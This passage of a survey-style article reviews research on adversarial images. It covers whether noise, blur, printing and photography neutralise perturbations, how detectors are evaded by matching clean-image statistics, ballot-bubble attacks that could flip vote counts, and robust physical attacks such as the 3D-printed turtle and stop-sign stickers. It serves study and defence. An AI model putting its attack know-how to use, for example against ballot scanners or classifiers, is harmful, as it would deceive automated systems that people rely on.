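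They then repeated the test with larger adversarial perturbations. The range of noise levels that restored the correct label narrowed until no amount of noise worked, even though the perturbation was still too faint for a person to see. An attacker can therefore defeat this use of noise by pushing the image further past the boundary, without knowing how much noise the engineer will add.

Stronger noise also harms clean images, which limits how much the engineer can add. In a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, uniform noise of up to 0.03 per value reduced clean accuracy only from 93.6% to 92.6%. Noise of up to 0.07 reduced it to 85.2%, and noise of up to 0.1 reduced it to 70.7%.

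How far an attack moves an image past the decision boundary also helps to explain why some experiments find little recovery. Roth and colleagues used a standard iterative attack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Along a straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, the label changed on average after 43% of the distance, so the attack went well beyond the boundary. When they added noise, the probability of the correct class rose faster than that of any other alternative to the adversarial class, but it generally did not overtake the adversarial class. For the same kind of network and image, the correct label can therefore seem easy or hard to restore, depending on whether the attacker sought the smallest perturbation or the most confident error.

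An attacker who expects some disturbance can make perturbations that are even harder to undo. Dziedzic and Krishnan computed perturbations to survive one kind of random noise, Laplace noise, and tested them against that and other disturbances. The network's accuracy was 47% under Laplace noise, 24% under Gaussian noise, and only 3% when they removed some of the fine detail instead, although the perturbations were designed only for Laplace noise.

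### Why blur and noise have different effects

Noise leaves the perturbation in the image and adds something else to it, while blur can remove the perturbation itself. The difference is easiest to see in a linear classifier with weights w. Let x be the clean image, δ the perturbation, n the noise and B the blur. The scores are

with noise: w·x + w·δ + w·n

with blur: w·Bx + w·Bδ

The noise term w·n is zero on average, so it does not reduce the attacker's contribution w·δ. Blur replaces the perturbation δ with Bδ, which may be much smaller.

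How much a blur shrinks a perturbation depends on the perturbation's pattern. A common blur replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of a 3 by 3 square, with weights of 4/16 for the centre, 2/16 for each of the four pixels beside it and 1/16 for each corner. If a perturbation alternates between +8 and −8 grey levels like a chessboard, the average is 8 × (4 − 8 + 4)/16 = 0, and the perturbation disappears. If it adds 8 grey levels everywhere in the square, the average is still 8. Most of the content of a photograph also changes little from one pixel to the next, so it survives the blur.

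Gu and Rigazio inferred from their results that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail. They also used a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, which removed much of the perturbation instead of adding noise to it. This cut one simple network's error rate on adversarial digits from 99.9% to 5.0%, even though the autoencoder had been trained only on Gaussian noise.

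In *Developing and Defeating Adversarial Examples*, McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser (2020) attacked YOLOv3, a network that detects people and other objects in images. They designed a visible patch of 100 by 100 pixels that could keep the network from detecting a person.

| Image | Average confidence that a person is present |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.904 |
| With patch | 0.189 |
| With patch and noise | 0.187 |
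| With patch and 3 by 3 blur | 0.817 |

The noise in the table had a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and noise of up to 100 levels didn't help either. But the table's averages come from the 32 images that McDiarmid-Sterling and Moser used to design the patch. On the only three other images they had for testing, blur raised the average confidence from 0.297 to 0.937, while noise lowered it to 0.153. The patch could also change pixels by any amount, so noise of 10 grey levels was comparatively weak. The test shows that blur can succeed where noise fails, but it's a poor guide to how either would affect a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph.

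Dziedzic and Krishnan tested faint perturbations and found no general advantage for methods that remove fine detail. Against attacks that were not designed to withstand any disturbance, noise and compression restored the correct label nearly equally often when they changed the image by the same total amount. This is probably because those attacks left the images so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance could move them back across it. The kind of disturbance should matter more when the image is further inside the wrong class.

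Unlike random noise, blur is a fixed operation, so an attacker can compute gradients through it and put the perturbation into coarse patterns that survive. An autoencoder has the same weakness. When Gu and Rigazio attacked a classifier and its autoencoder as a single network, they needed smaller perturbations than for the classifier alone. For their convolutional network, the average distortion fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

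### Noise as a detector

Noise may reveal that an image is adversarial even when it doesn't restore the correct label. Roth and colleagues built a detector that measures how noise changes the gap between the predicted class's score and every other class's score. Suppose a network gives an image a score of 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and noise changes the average scores to 7.5 and 6.5. The network still predicts "cat", but the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 1. If noise rarely shrinks the gap this much in clean images of cats, the detector flags the image as adversarial and suggests "dog" as the true class.

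When the attacker ignored the detector, it caught 99.1% of adversarial images for one CIFAR-10 network and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Another classifier, trained on the changes in the scores, gave the correct label for 92.7% of these adversarial images. Roth and colleagues also tried an attack that averaged its loss over noisy copies of the image. The detector still caught 71.4% of the resulting adversarial images and wrongly flagged 4.5% of clean ones.

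Tramèr and colleagues explain that this attack had the wrong objective. An ordinary iterative attack makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong class. Noise then reduces this confidence by an abnormal amount, which the detector picks up even if the label doesn't change. An attack that minimizes the perturbation has the opposite problem, because noise often changes the label. An adversarial image can escape detection only if the network's confidence in its label and the label's stability under noise are both similar to those of an ordinary image.

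Tramèr and colleagues therefore chose a clean image from another class and adjusted the adversarial image until the network gave both the same scores. With this change alone, the detector caught only 17% of the adversarial images when it used a single kind of noise. When they also matched the scores over many noisy copies, the detector caught none. The perturbation budget was still 8/255, and every adversarial image fooled the classifier.

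Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, independently reached almost the same result. Their attack imitates the average scores of clean images in the target class, both with and without noise. At one noise level, and with a 5% false positive rate on clean images, the detector caught 99.9% of adversarial images from an ordinary attack but only 2.2% of those from the new one. The new adversarial images were nearly as stable under noise as clean images.

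Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on these imitations. It caught 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attack was adapted to it. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught 2.9%, less than the share of clean images it could wrongly flag.

*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that measures how much noise changes the network's output and how many gradient steps it takes to change the label. It uses both tests because an attacker can make an image stable in noise by moving it deeper into the wrong class, whereas clean photographs are usually both stable and close to a class boundary. The detector classifies an image as adversarial if it is too sensitive to noise or needs too many steps to change its label.

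In the researchers' own tests on ImageNet, the combined detector caught at least 49% of adversarial images under every version of an attack designed to evade both checks, while wrongly flagging 20% of clean images. The attack was allowed perturbations large enough to be visible. The researchers argued that an attacker who gets better at evading one check must get worse at evading the other.

To pass both checks, Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial image that the network classified with high confidence, then moved it in a straight line towards the clean image. If the image was too far from the boundary, they moved it closer, and if it was too sensitive to noise, they moved it farther away. They often found a point on this line that passed both checks. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images.

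Only some attacks, therefore, produce adversarial images that are sensitive to noise. Premise 1 holds when an attacker stops at the smallest perturbation that causes an error, but not when the attacker uses the rest of the perturbation budget to make the error stable.

### A perturbation fixed in advance

The attacker in these experiments could revise the perturbation after learning about the noise. Some artists add a faint perturbation to their pictures that is meant to stop an image generator from learning their style, but this perturbation is fixed once the pictures are published. Someone who wants to copy the style can then choose any transformation to apply to the pictures before training the generator on them.

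In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested three such protection tools on the work of ten artists. People compared images from a generator trained on protected pictures with images from one trained on unprotected pictures. If the protection had no effect, people would prefer each kind about half the time.

Adding noise to the protected pictures weakened all three tools. The most effective method added noise and then cleaned up the result with an existing image-enhancement model. With that method, people preferred the images made from protected pictures more than 40% of the time for the median artist, whichever tool was used. Noise damages a picture, but the enhancement model repairs much of that damage, so the combination comes closer than noise alone to what premise 3 requires.

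The added noise was only partly responsible for defeating the protection. When Hönig and colleagues used a different standard training program, without trying to remove the perturbation, one of the tools, Glaze, offered much less protection than its makers had reported. Artists therefore have to anticipate that a copier may change the training as well as the picture.

Glaze's developers responded with a new version designed to resist the specific methods in the study. It can protect pictures that artists publish after its release, but copies of earlier pictures still carry the old perturbation.

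## What printing, scanning and photographing do to adversarial images

Premises 2 and 3 are that printing and photographing disturb an image as random noise does, and that this removes the effect of an adversarial perturbation but leaves the content of the picture intact. Random noise mostly helps when the image is just past the decision boundary, whereas blur can remove the perturbation itself. The protection from printing and photographing therefore depends on whether they act more like noise or more like blur.

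### From pixels to paper and back

Most printers can't print grey. At each position they either put down a dot or leave the paper white, as *Noise and Function* (2016) explains. They imitate grey by varying the share of positions that get a dot in each small area, which is called halftoning or dithering. A printer that treats each 3 by 3 block of positions as one patch can print only ten shades, from no dots to nine. Each shade differs from the next by about 28 grey levels, so changing a single pixel by 8 levels may not alter the print at all.

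Finer printers lose less detail. At 1,200 dots per inch, an image printed at 200 pixels per inch has 36 dots for each pixel, and each dot changes the pixel's shade by about 7 grey levels. Suppose the printer blackens each dot at random, with a probability equal to the pixel's darkness. The printed shade of a mid-grey pixel then has a standard deviation of about 21 grey levels, which hides a change of 8 levels in that pixel. But the average shade still moves by 8 levels. In a linear classifier with 2,000 pixels and weights of equal magnitude, the attacker's changes together shift the score about 17 times as much as the random dots typically do.

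Ordinary printers usually place their dots in a fixed pattern, so the errors they introduce depend on the picture and largely repeat each time someone prints it.

The paper an image is printed on also adds irregularities. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* used thin onion-skin paper, which is presumably less even than office paper. The unevenness of the onion-skin paper appeared to be the strongest source of noise, while the scanner added little beyond rounding to 256 levels.

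Printing and scanning also change brightness, contrast and colour, and mix neighbouring pixels. The model in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources* (2019) combines these effects with noise that is stronger near edges and on dark pixels. Some of its settings depend on the device and are hard to determine. *Low-Cost Anti-Copying 2D Barcode by Exploiting Channel Noise Characteristics* (2020) adds scaling, rotation and aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a scanner samples fine detail too coarsely.

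A camera blurs the picture if the lens is out of focus or the hand moves. To imitate a camera, *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) used motion blur 3 to 7 pixels wide and random noise with a standard deviation of at most 0.02, or about 5 grey levels. The blur is wide enough to erase a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel, but the noise is weaker than 8 levels, a common limit on adversarial perturbations.

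Software then has to find the picture in the photograph, straighten it and resize it for the network. Many devices also save the photograph as a JPEG, a compressed format that discards fine detail.

| Step | What it does to the pixel values | Does it act like random noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Dithering | Replaces shades with patterns of dots | Partly, though the pattern often repeats |
| Paper grain and sensor noise | Add small errors unrelated to the network | Yes |
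| Lighting and colour changes | Shift many pixels together | No |
| Blur | Averages neighbouring pixels | No |
| Misalignment and resizing | Move the pattern relative to the pixel grid | No |
| JPEG compression | Rounds away fine detail | No |

Premise 2 is therefore accurate for only a small part of the chain. As a result, printing and photographing are more effective than noise against a fine perturbation, but an attacker can also predict their effects more easily.

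### Why a slight misalignment matters

A perturbation fools a linear classifier because the change to each pixel has the same sign as that pixel's weight. Shifting the picture by one pixel leaves it looking the same, but if the signs of neighbouring weights are unrelated, about half of the changes then line up with weights of the opposite sign. The effects of the changes then cancel, as they would for random noise.

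OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) describes an attack that made the Inception v3 network label a picture of a cat "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by 0.2% was enough to undo the error. On an image 299 pixels wide, the usual size for that network, this moves even the outermost pixels by only 0.3 of a pixel.

Luo, Boix and colleagues had already proposed a defence of this kind in 2015, in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. Foveation means applying the network to a selected region of the image and discarding the rest, which changes the position and size of the object. They argue that networks trained on ImageNet tolerate such changes to an object, but that this tolerance doesn't extend to the perturbation. This is a good reason to expect premise 3 to hold at least sometimes, since ordinary training shows a network dogs in many positions but never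 the same adversarial perturbation in different positions.

### Photographs of printed adversarial images

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures side by side on a Ricoh office printer at 600 dots per inch, then photographed the pages with a Nexus 5x phone. They pointed the phone roughly straight at the page but did not carefully control the lighting, angle or distance. Codes printed in the corners let software straighten the page and crop each picture. If the software missed a code, they discarded the whole photograph, which usually removed 3% to 6% of the images.

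They then gave the pictures to Inception v3, the network they had attacked. For each attack and perturbation budget, they tested 102 randomly chosen images and 102 preselected ones. The network had classified the clean version of each preselected image correctly and the adversarial version wrongly, with a confidence of at least 80%.

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure how often the correct label returned. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. If there are 40 such images and photographing restores the correct label for 10 of them, the destruction rate is 25%.

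| Budget (grey levels) | One-step, random images | One-step, preselected | Iterative, random images | Iterative, preselected | Least likely class, random images | Least likely class, preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 40.4% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 14.6% | 52.1% | 64.7% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 32.4% | 52.4% | 77.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% | 82.1% | 93.1% |

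The iterative attack aimed at the least likely class was by far the most effective before printing, but the least effective once the images had been printed and photographed. With pixel changes of up to 16 levels, the network correctly classified 1.0% of the randomly chosen adversarial images before printing and 60.0% of their photographs. It correctly classified 71.1% of the photographs of clean images.

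The same printer and phone gave no overall protection against the one-step attack. Accuracy at 16 levels was 36.3% before printing and 36.4% afterwards. Photographing the prints led the network to classify a few images correctly again, but also to misclassify others that it had got right despite the attack.

The samples are small. In the one-step test at 16 levels, only about 50 of the 102 random images could be used to calculate the destruction rate, so 12.5% is about six images. The difference between 12.5% and 72.2% is far too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the table could be.

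The photographs of clean images are also relevant to premise 3. Across the twelve tests with random images, photographing lowered accuracy on clean images by between 1 and 11 percentage points, so the process mostly preserved the content of the pictures.

### Why the most confident errors often disappeared

Preselecting images that the network misclassified confidently lowered the destruction rate for the one-step attack, but raised it for both iterative attacks at every budget. If photographing acted like random noise near a flat boundary, it would restore fewer of the images deep inside the wrong class, so preselection would have lowered the rate for the iterative attacks too.

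Kurakin and colleagues suggest that an iterative attack often reaches high confidence by precisely coordinating changes to many pixels, and that printing and photographing disrupt this coordination. A more confident error can be easier to undo. For example, suppose a clean image has a score of 5, and any score below zero gives the wrong label. A coarse perturbation lowers the score by 8, to −3, and a fine one lowers it by 15, to −10. If photographing preserves 80% of the coarse perturbation's effect but only 20% of the fine one's, the first score becomes −1.4, which is still an error, and the second becomes 2, which gives the correct label.

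Preselection may also have favoured pictures that were easy for the network to recognise, which would make their correct labels easier to restore. Kurakin and colleagues did not separate this effect from the one they proposed.

They tested some parts of the chain separately on a computer, using 1,000 images and attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels. Changes in brightness and contrast restored the correct label for fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the one-step and ordinary iterative attacks, and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression restored more, in some cases 80% to 90% of the images from iterative attacks, but none restored them all. A dim room can change pixel values far more than the attack did without undoing it, because it changes neighbouring pixels together.

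### Simulated scans of handwritten digits

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They considered a bank that scans the handwritten amount on a cheque. They printed and scanned an image to see how it changed, then simulated those changes on 10,000 adversarial MNIST digits from each of two attacks. One attack used the sign of the gradient, and the other used the gradient itself, which gives fainter perturbations.

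| Transformation | Clean digits correct | Gradient-sign examples correct | Raw-gradient examples correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Random noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop to 27 by 27 pixels and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four together | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Combined prediction from five crops | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
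| Conversion to pure black and white | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

Cropping and resizing restored far more of the gradient-sign examples than noise did, which fits the argument about misalignment. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the noise may have been weak. It hardly affected clean digits, and Graese and colleagues give its standard deviation as 0.25 without stating the scale.

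Conversion to black and white, or binarisation, worked almost perfectly because the digits contain very little grey. If an attack raises a black pixel from 0 to 51 and lowers a white one from 255 to 204, a threshold near the middle of the range returns both to their original values. Only the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke can end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Binarising an ordinary photograph would destroy most of its content.

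The attacks were also easy to undo. For the gradient-sign examples, the perturbation grew only until the network made an error, which left each digit just across the decision boundary. By contrast, Kurakin and colleagues' one-step attack always applied the largest perturbation allowed, and when that was 16 levels, most of the images that fooled the network still did so after being printed and photographed. Graese and colleagues tried the four simulated changes on 15,000 adversarial ImageNet pictures and restored the correct label for only 63% of them.

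They nevertheless concluded that for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". Their evidence supports this for well-binarised digits with faint perturbations, but it doesn't cover an attacker who makes larger changes or blackens a few pixels completely. They also acknowledged that scanning offers no protection if the attacker can send a digital file directly, for example to get past an image filter.

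Graese and colleagues' argument about self-driving cars is weaker. A car's camera might photograph a sign 30 times in a second. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a wrong label, at least half of the frames would be wrong only about 4 times in 100 million, though Graese and colleagues put the chance at about one in a million. But all 30 frames show the same perturbation, so the errors may not be independent. Suppose that one adversarial sign in ten fools the network in every frame and the others never do. The error rate per frame would still be 10%, but the car would misread one sign in ten.

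### The dispute over road signs

The argument about cars continued in 2017. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) recall filming adversarial stop signs outdoors in earlier work and finding little effect on a detector. They had suggested that changes in distance and angle disrupt the pattern. OpenAI replied within five days with a printed picture of a kitten that fooled a classifier, according to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*. OpenAI agreed that ordinary adversarial images fail after small transformations, but it had made images that worked across many scales and angles.

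Ivan Evtimov and colleagues then put posters and stickers on stop signs and fooled two road-sign classifiers from various distances and angles. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

A classifier labels the picture it is given, while a detector must first find the objects in a larger scene. Evtimov and colleagues cut out each sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. Lu and colleagues argue that this removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector places its box around a sign less precisely, so the pattern would also have to work off-centre. The detector also processes more pixels and more of the surroundings.

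They were also puzzled that a network's errors stay consistent as the viewpoint changes. The network may learn this consistency from seeing real objects at many angles, though they considered this unproved. Ilyas and colleagues later found that some perturbations contain patterns useful for recognising real images, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object. The same group soon published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the method of Evtimov and colleagues, using posters and stickers that made a detector fail to detect a stop sign.

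These attacks used changes that anyone could see. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes the altered signs from Evtimov's group as "far from subtle" and points out that it would be easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) says that attacks on detectors need large perturbations so that the camera can capture them. The dispute therefore settled whether a physical object can fool a detector, but not whether a perturbation of a few grey levels still works after being photographed.

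### Hiding a vote in a blank bubble

Recent tests with election ballots come closer to the original question, because the perturbation has to be hard to see and survive a real printer and scanner. American voters usually mark a paper ballot by filling in a small oval, or bubble, which a machine then classifies as blank or marked. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls the ballot printing company and prints a bubble that looks blank to the voter but that the machine classifies as marked.

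They trained six classifiers on greyscale images of 40 by 50 pixels: a linear support vector machine, a small convolutional network, the larger convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-20, and two vision transformers, CaiT and Twins. None of these models is known to be used in real voting machines.

Standard attacks failed at first on some of the convolutional networks. ResNet-20, for example, gave the two classes raw scores of about 49 and −49. The computer rounded the resulting probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, which made the gradient zero. Mahmood and colleagues solved this by computing the gradient from the difference between the raw scores. Without this correction, these networks would have seemed robust even before the ballots were printed.

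### Damage to clean images

The printer's dots made even clean bubbles darker and noisier. Accuracy on a mixture of blank and filled bubbles fell from 100% to 75.0% for the small convolutional network and to 76.4% for ResNet-20. Mahmood and colleagues therefore added a denoising autoencoder trained on pairs of images from before and after printing. It raised accuracy on printed bubbles to at least 99.6% for the three neural networks they checked and to 92.4% for the support vector machine.

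Premise 3 can therefore fail even when the classifier only has to tell a blank oval from a filled one, unless it has been prepared in some way for printed images.

Printing and scanning do more harm to classifiers that need fine detail. James, Gupta and Raviv (2020), in *Printing and Scanning Attack for Image Counter Forensics*, studied networks that detect whether someone has blurred, compressed or otherwise processed an image. Two leading detectors were about 99% accurate on the original files but were vulnerable to printing and scanning, even without an adversarial perturbation. James and colleagues also found that a detector that was accurate on images from one printer was not necessarily accurate on the same images from another.

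A similar problem affects detectors of morphed passport photographs, which blend two people's faces. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) tested eight such detectors on 5,687 printed and scanned images and found them fragile. In both tasks, the classifier needs to detect a faint pattern, which is lost in any process that removes faint patterns.

### Which attacks survived on the ballots

For the main test, Mahmood and colleagues made adversarial versions of 500 blank bubbles for each model. They printed the images on a laser printer at 1,200 dots per inch, scanned them at 200, aligned the scans and passed them through the denoiser. They judged changes within a budget of 16/255 to be imperceptible on paper.

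| Model | Robust accuracy before printing, 4/255 | Before printing, 16/255 | After printing and scanning, 16/255 | After printing and scanning, 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CaiT | 100% | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Twins | 4.4% | 0% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 0% | 96.2% | 80.4% |
| Small convolutional network | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 81.2% |

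How much printing and scanning weakened the attack depended on the model. Before printing, perturbations with a budget of 16/255 defeated every model. After printing and scanning, they still defeated the support vector machine completely and CaiT on most bubbles, but had no effect on VGG-16 or the small convolutional network.

A model's vulnerability before printing did not predict its vulnerability afterward. Before printing, ResNet-20 failed on every bubble at 4/255, while CaiT withstood that budget. But CaiT did much worse than ResNet-20 on printed bubbles at 16/255. Mahmood and colleagues noticed that the perturbations for CaiT and the support vector machine looked the most pronounced. A coarser pattern would be more likely to survive the printer and the denoiser, but they did not test this explanation.

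A robust accuracy of 90% would not protect a close election. Suppose that 45% of voters choose one candidate, 43% choose the other and 12% leave the contest blank. If every ballot carries a perturbed bubble for the trailing candidate and the machine misreads one in ten, that candidate gains 1.2 percentage points from the blank ballots.

The misreading adds a second vote in the same contest on ballots for the leader. If 30% of the affected voters submit the ballot anyway, the leader loses 1.35 points and the trailing candidate wins 44.2% to 43.65%. Mahmood and colleagues work through a similar example.

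### A different attack works best on paper

The 2025 study limited only the largest change to any pixel. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, compared six types of attack. They tested each type against four models at six limits on the size of the perturbation, with 1,000 bubbles per test, and printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial examples in total. Half the bubbles were blank and half were filled.

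Using both blank and filled bubbles makes the scores easy to misread. At moderate budgets, the attacks often made the machine read every blank bubble as marked but no filled bubble as blank. Robust accuracy is then 0.5, which looks like partial protection, but the attacker needs only the blank bubbles and has succeeded completely. If all the errors are on blank bubbles, the share of blank bubbles read as marked is twice the error rate. The table below gives this share for printed bubbles in both studies. For Kamal and colleagues, it is calculated by doubling the error rate. Mahmood and colleagues tested only blank bubbles on paper, so the share is the error rate itself.

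| Model | Maximum change 16/255, Mahmood and colleagues | Maximum change 16/255, Kamal and colleagues | Sum of changes 20, Kamal and colleagues | Euclidean length 2, Kamal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 100% | 83% | 79% | 90% |
| CaiT | 86% | 92% | nearly 100% | 99% |
| ResNet-20 | 4% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 11% |

On this measure, the studies' results closely match for the attack they have in common, even though they used different printers, training data and denoisers. Printing protects ResNet-20 and VGG-16 against this attack but gives little protection to the other two models.

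On the computer, the attack that limited Euclidean length was strongest or tied for strongest on all four models. When the images were printed, Kamal and colleagues found that the attack limiting the sum of changes was strongest on three models, and the Euclidean attack was strongest on the support vector machine. The evidence for this reversal comes mostly from VGG-16. On CaiT, the two attacks differed by about two bubbles in a thousand. On ResNet-20, the strongest attack lowered accuracy only from 97.6% on clean printed bubbles to 97.1%.

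Against VGG-16, the attack that worked better when printed made a much smaller total change. Changing each of a bubble's 2,000 pixels by 16/255 gives a sum of about 125, whereas the more successful attack had a limit of 20. A limit on the sum favours large changes to a few pixels. A printer may reproduce a few dark specks more reliably than a faint grey tint over the whole bubble, although Kamal and colleagues did not establish why this attack worked better.

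They checked whether the successful perturbations were the ones that the printer reproduced most faithfully. They compared each perturbation before and after printing by typical pixel error, the difference between the distributions of values, and a standard measure of visual similarity. None of the three measures predicted which attack would work. By two of them, the most faithfully printed attack was one that changed a single pixel, and it fooled none of the models once printed.

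This comparison is flawed because the single-pixel attack rarely worked even before printing, so there were almost no successful attacks for printing to undo. A destruction rate would be a better test because it counts only attacks that worked before printing. When the attacker could change 20 pixels, the attack fooled ResNet-20 on every blank bubble before printing and on about 71% afterwards.

Six election-security experts judged which perturbations they could not notice, and Kamal and colleagues set each limit to the most common answer over all the models. For CaiT, however, every expert chose 4 or less for the sum of changes, where the study used 20, and 8/255 or less for the maximum change, where it used 16/255. With limits of 4 and 8/255, the attacks turned about 51% and 6% of CaiT's blank bubbles into marks, respectively. The attack with a Euclidean length of 2 is more worrying, because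 it succeeded on 99% of the blank bubbles and four of the six experts accepted a length of at least 2 for CaiT.

### What the ballot attacks ignored

In both studies, the researchers computed the perturbations for the classifier alone, without accounting for the printer, scanner and denoiser they added afterwards. Some of the protection may come from the denoiser rather than from printing and scanning. Mahmood and colleagues observed that their denoiser blurred the bubbles, and Gu and Rigazio had already shown that a denoising autoencoder can remove much of a perturbation without any printing. Researchers could separate the two effects by passing the digital adversarial images through the same denoiser and comparing the results.

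A real attacker could also include the denoiser when computing the gradient, which Mahmood and colleagues suggest as a next step. They assume the attacker knows how the machine classifies a bubble, because American voting-system guidelines require manufacturers to publish their methods. The attacker could also print and scan trial versions, and would need only one successful bubble to copy onto every ballot.

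The high robust accuracies on printed images were therefore measured against attacks that were not designed to survive printing. Kurakin and colleagues did not design their attacks for the camera either, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound on what a specialised attack could achieve.

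## Attacks built to survive physical distortion

Contrary to Premise 4, an attacker can prepare for what a printer and a camera will do to an image. The attacker can't know the exact angle, lighting or sensor noise in advance, but does know roughly how much they are likely to vary. That is enough to compute a perturbation that works across the whole likely range.

### Expectation over transformation

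Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called this method expectation over transformation. An ordinary targeted attack looks for the image x′ to which the network gives the highest probability of a chosen wrong class, y*. Athalye and colleagues instead optimised an average:

maximise over x′: the average over t of [ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ × distance(t(x′), t(x)) ]

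x is the clean image, and t is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen collection, such as rotations, changes of brightness or added noise. The distance measures how different the clean and adversarial images look after the transformation, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes that difference. The attack estimates the average from a new sample of transformations at every step.

The logarithm favours perturbations that work under all the transformations. If the network gives y* a probability of 99% under one transformation and 1% under another, the average logarithm is −2.3. If the probability is 50% under both, the average is −0.7, which is better for the attacker.

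An example with a row of four pixels and two transformations shows what the averaging does. Suppose a linear classifier has the weights 7, −3, 7 and −3, and misclassifies the image if its score is below zero. The camera either leaves the row in place or shifts it by one pixel, moving the last pixel to the front. The clean image scores 6 in both positions, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most 1.

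| Changes to the four pixels | Score in place | Score when shifted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Ordinary attack: −1, +1, −1, +1 | −14 | 26 |
| Averaged attack: −1, −1, −1, −1 | −2 | −2 |

The ordinary attack uses the weights for the unshifted row and lowers the score by 20. After the shift, each change is multiplied by a weight of the opposite sign, so the same perturbation raises the score by 20. The averaged attack uses the mean of the two weights that can apply to each pixel, which is 2 for every pixel. Averaging cancels the parts of the gradient that reverse between the two positions, and the resulting perturbation lowers the score by 8 in both.

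This perturbation is coarser than the ordinary one and must also be larger. The ordinary attack needs a change of 0.3 per pixel to reduce the score to zero, while the averaged attack needs 0.75. If the weights were 5, −5, 5 and −5, their average would be zero, and no perturbation could lower the score in both positions.

Premise 4 is therefore true only when the transformed images share no pattern that an attacker can use. Athalye and colleagues give the extreme case of a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which would destroy the photograph along with the attack. A classifier that recognises real objects from many angles must respond to some patterns that survive the change of angle, and an attacker can imitate them.

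### A turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested the method on a computer, with 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a random target class for each. They resized, rotated, shifted, brightened or darkened the adversarial images and added Gaussian noise. On average, Inception v3 classified 96.4% of the transformed copies as the target class and 0.9% correctly. It classified 70.0% of the clean photographs correctly under the same transformations.

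For solid objects, the attack treated the whole process of viewing as the transformation. A program rendered an object with altered surface colours from random angles and distances, and the attack adjusted the colours until the network classified most of the views as the target class. Across 200 combinations of virtual object and target class, the average success rate was 83.4%.

The researchers then 3D-printed two of the objects in colour and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. Because the printer reproduced colours poorly, they had included random colour errors among the transformations. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave another wrong label in 31 and was right in ten. It classified unperturbed prints correctly every time.

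Two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works, but the turtle alone shows that an attacker can design an object that still fools a network when seen through a camera.

### Stickers on a stop sign

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reported the road-sign attacks that Lu and colleagues had disputed. Eykholt's team thought simulated transformations might miss some physical effects, so they also used photographs of real signs taken under varied conditions. In the best-known test, they restricted the perturbation to black and white stickers that resemble graffiti.

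The researchers photographed the stickered stop sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. A classifier trained on American signs labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15. They also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Similar stickers made for a second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, worked in 12 of 15 positions and 87.5% of frames.

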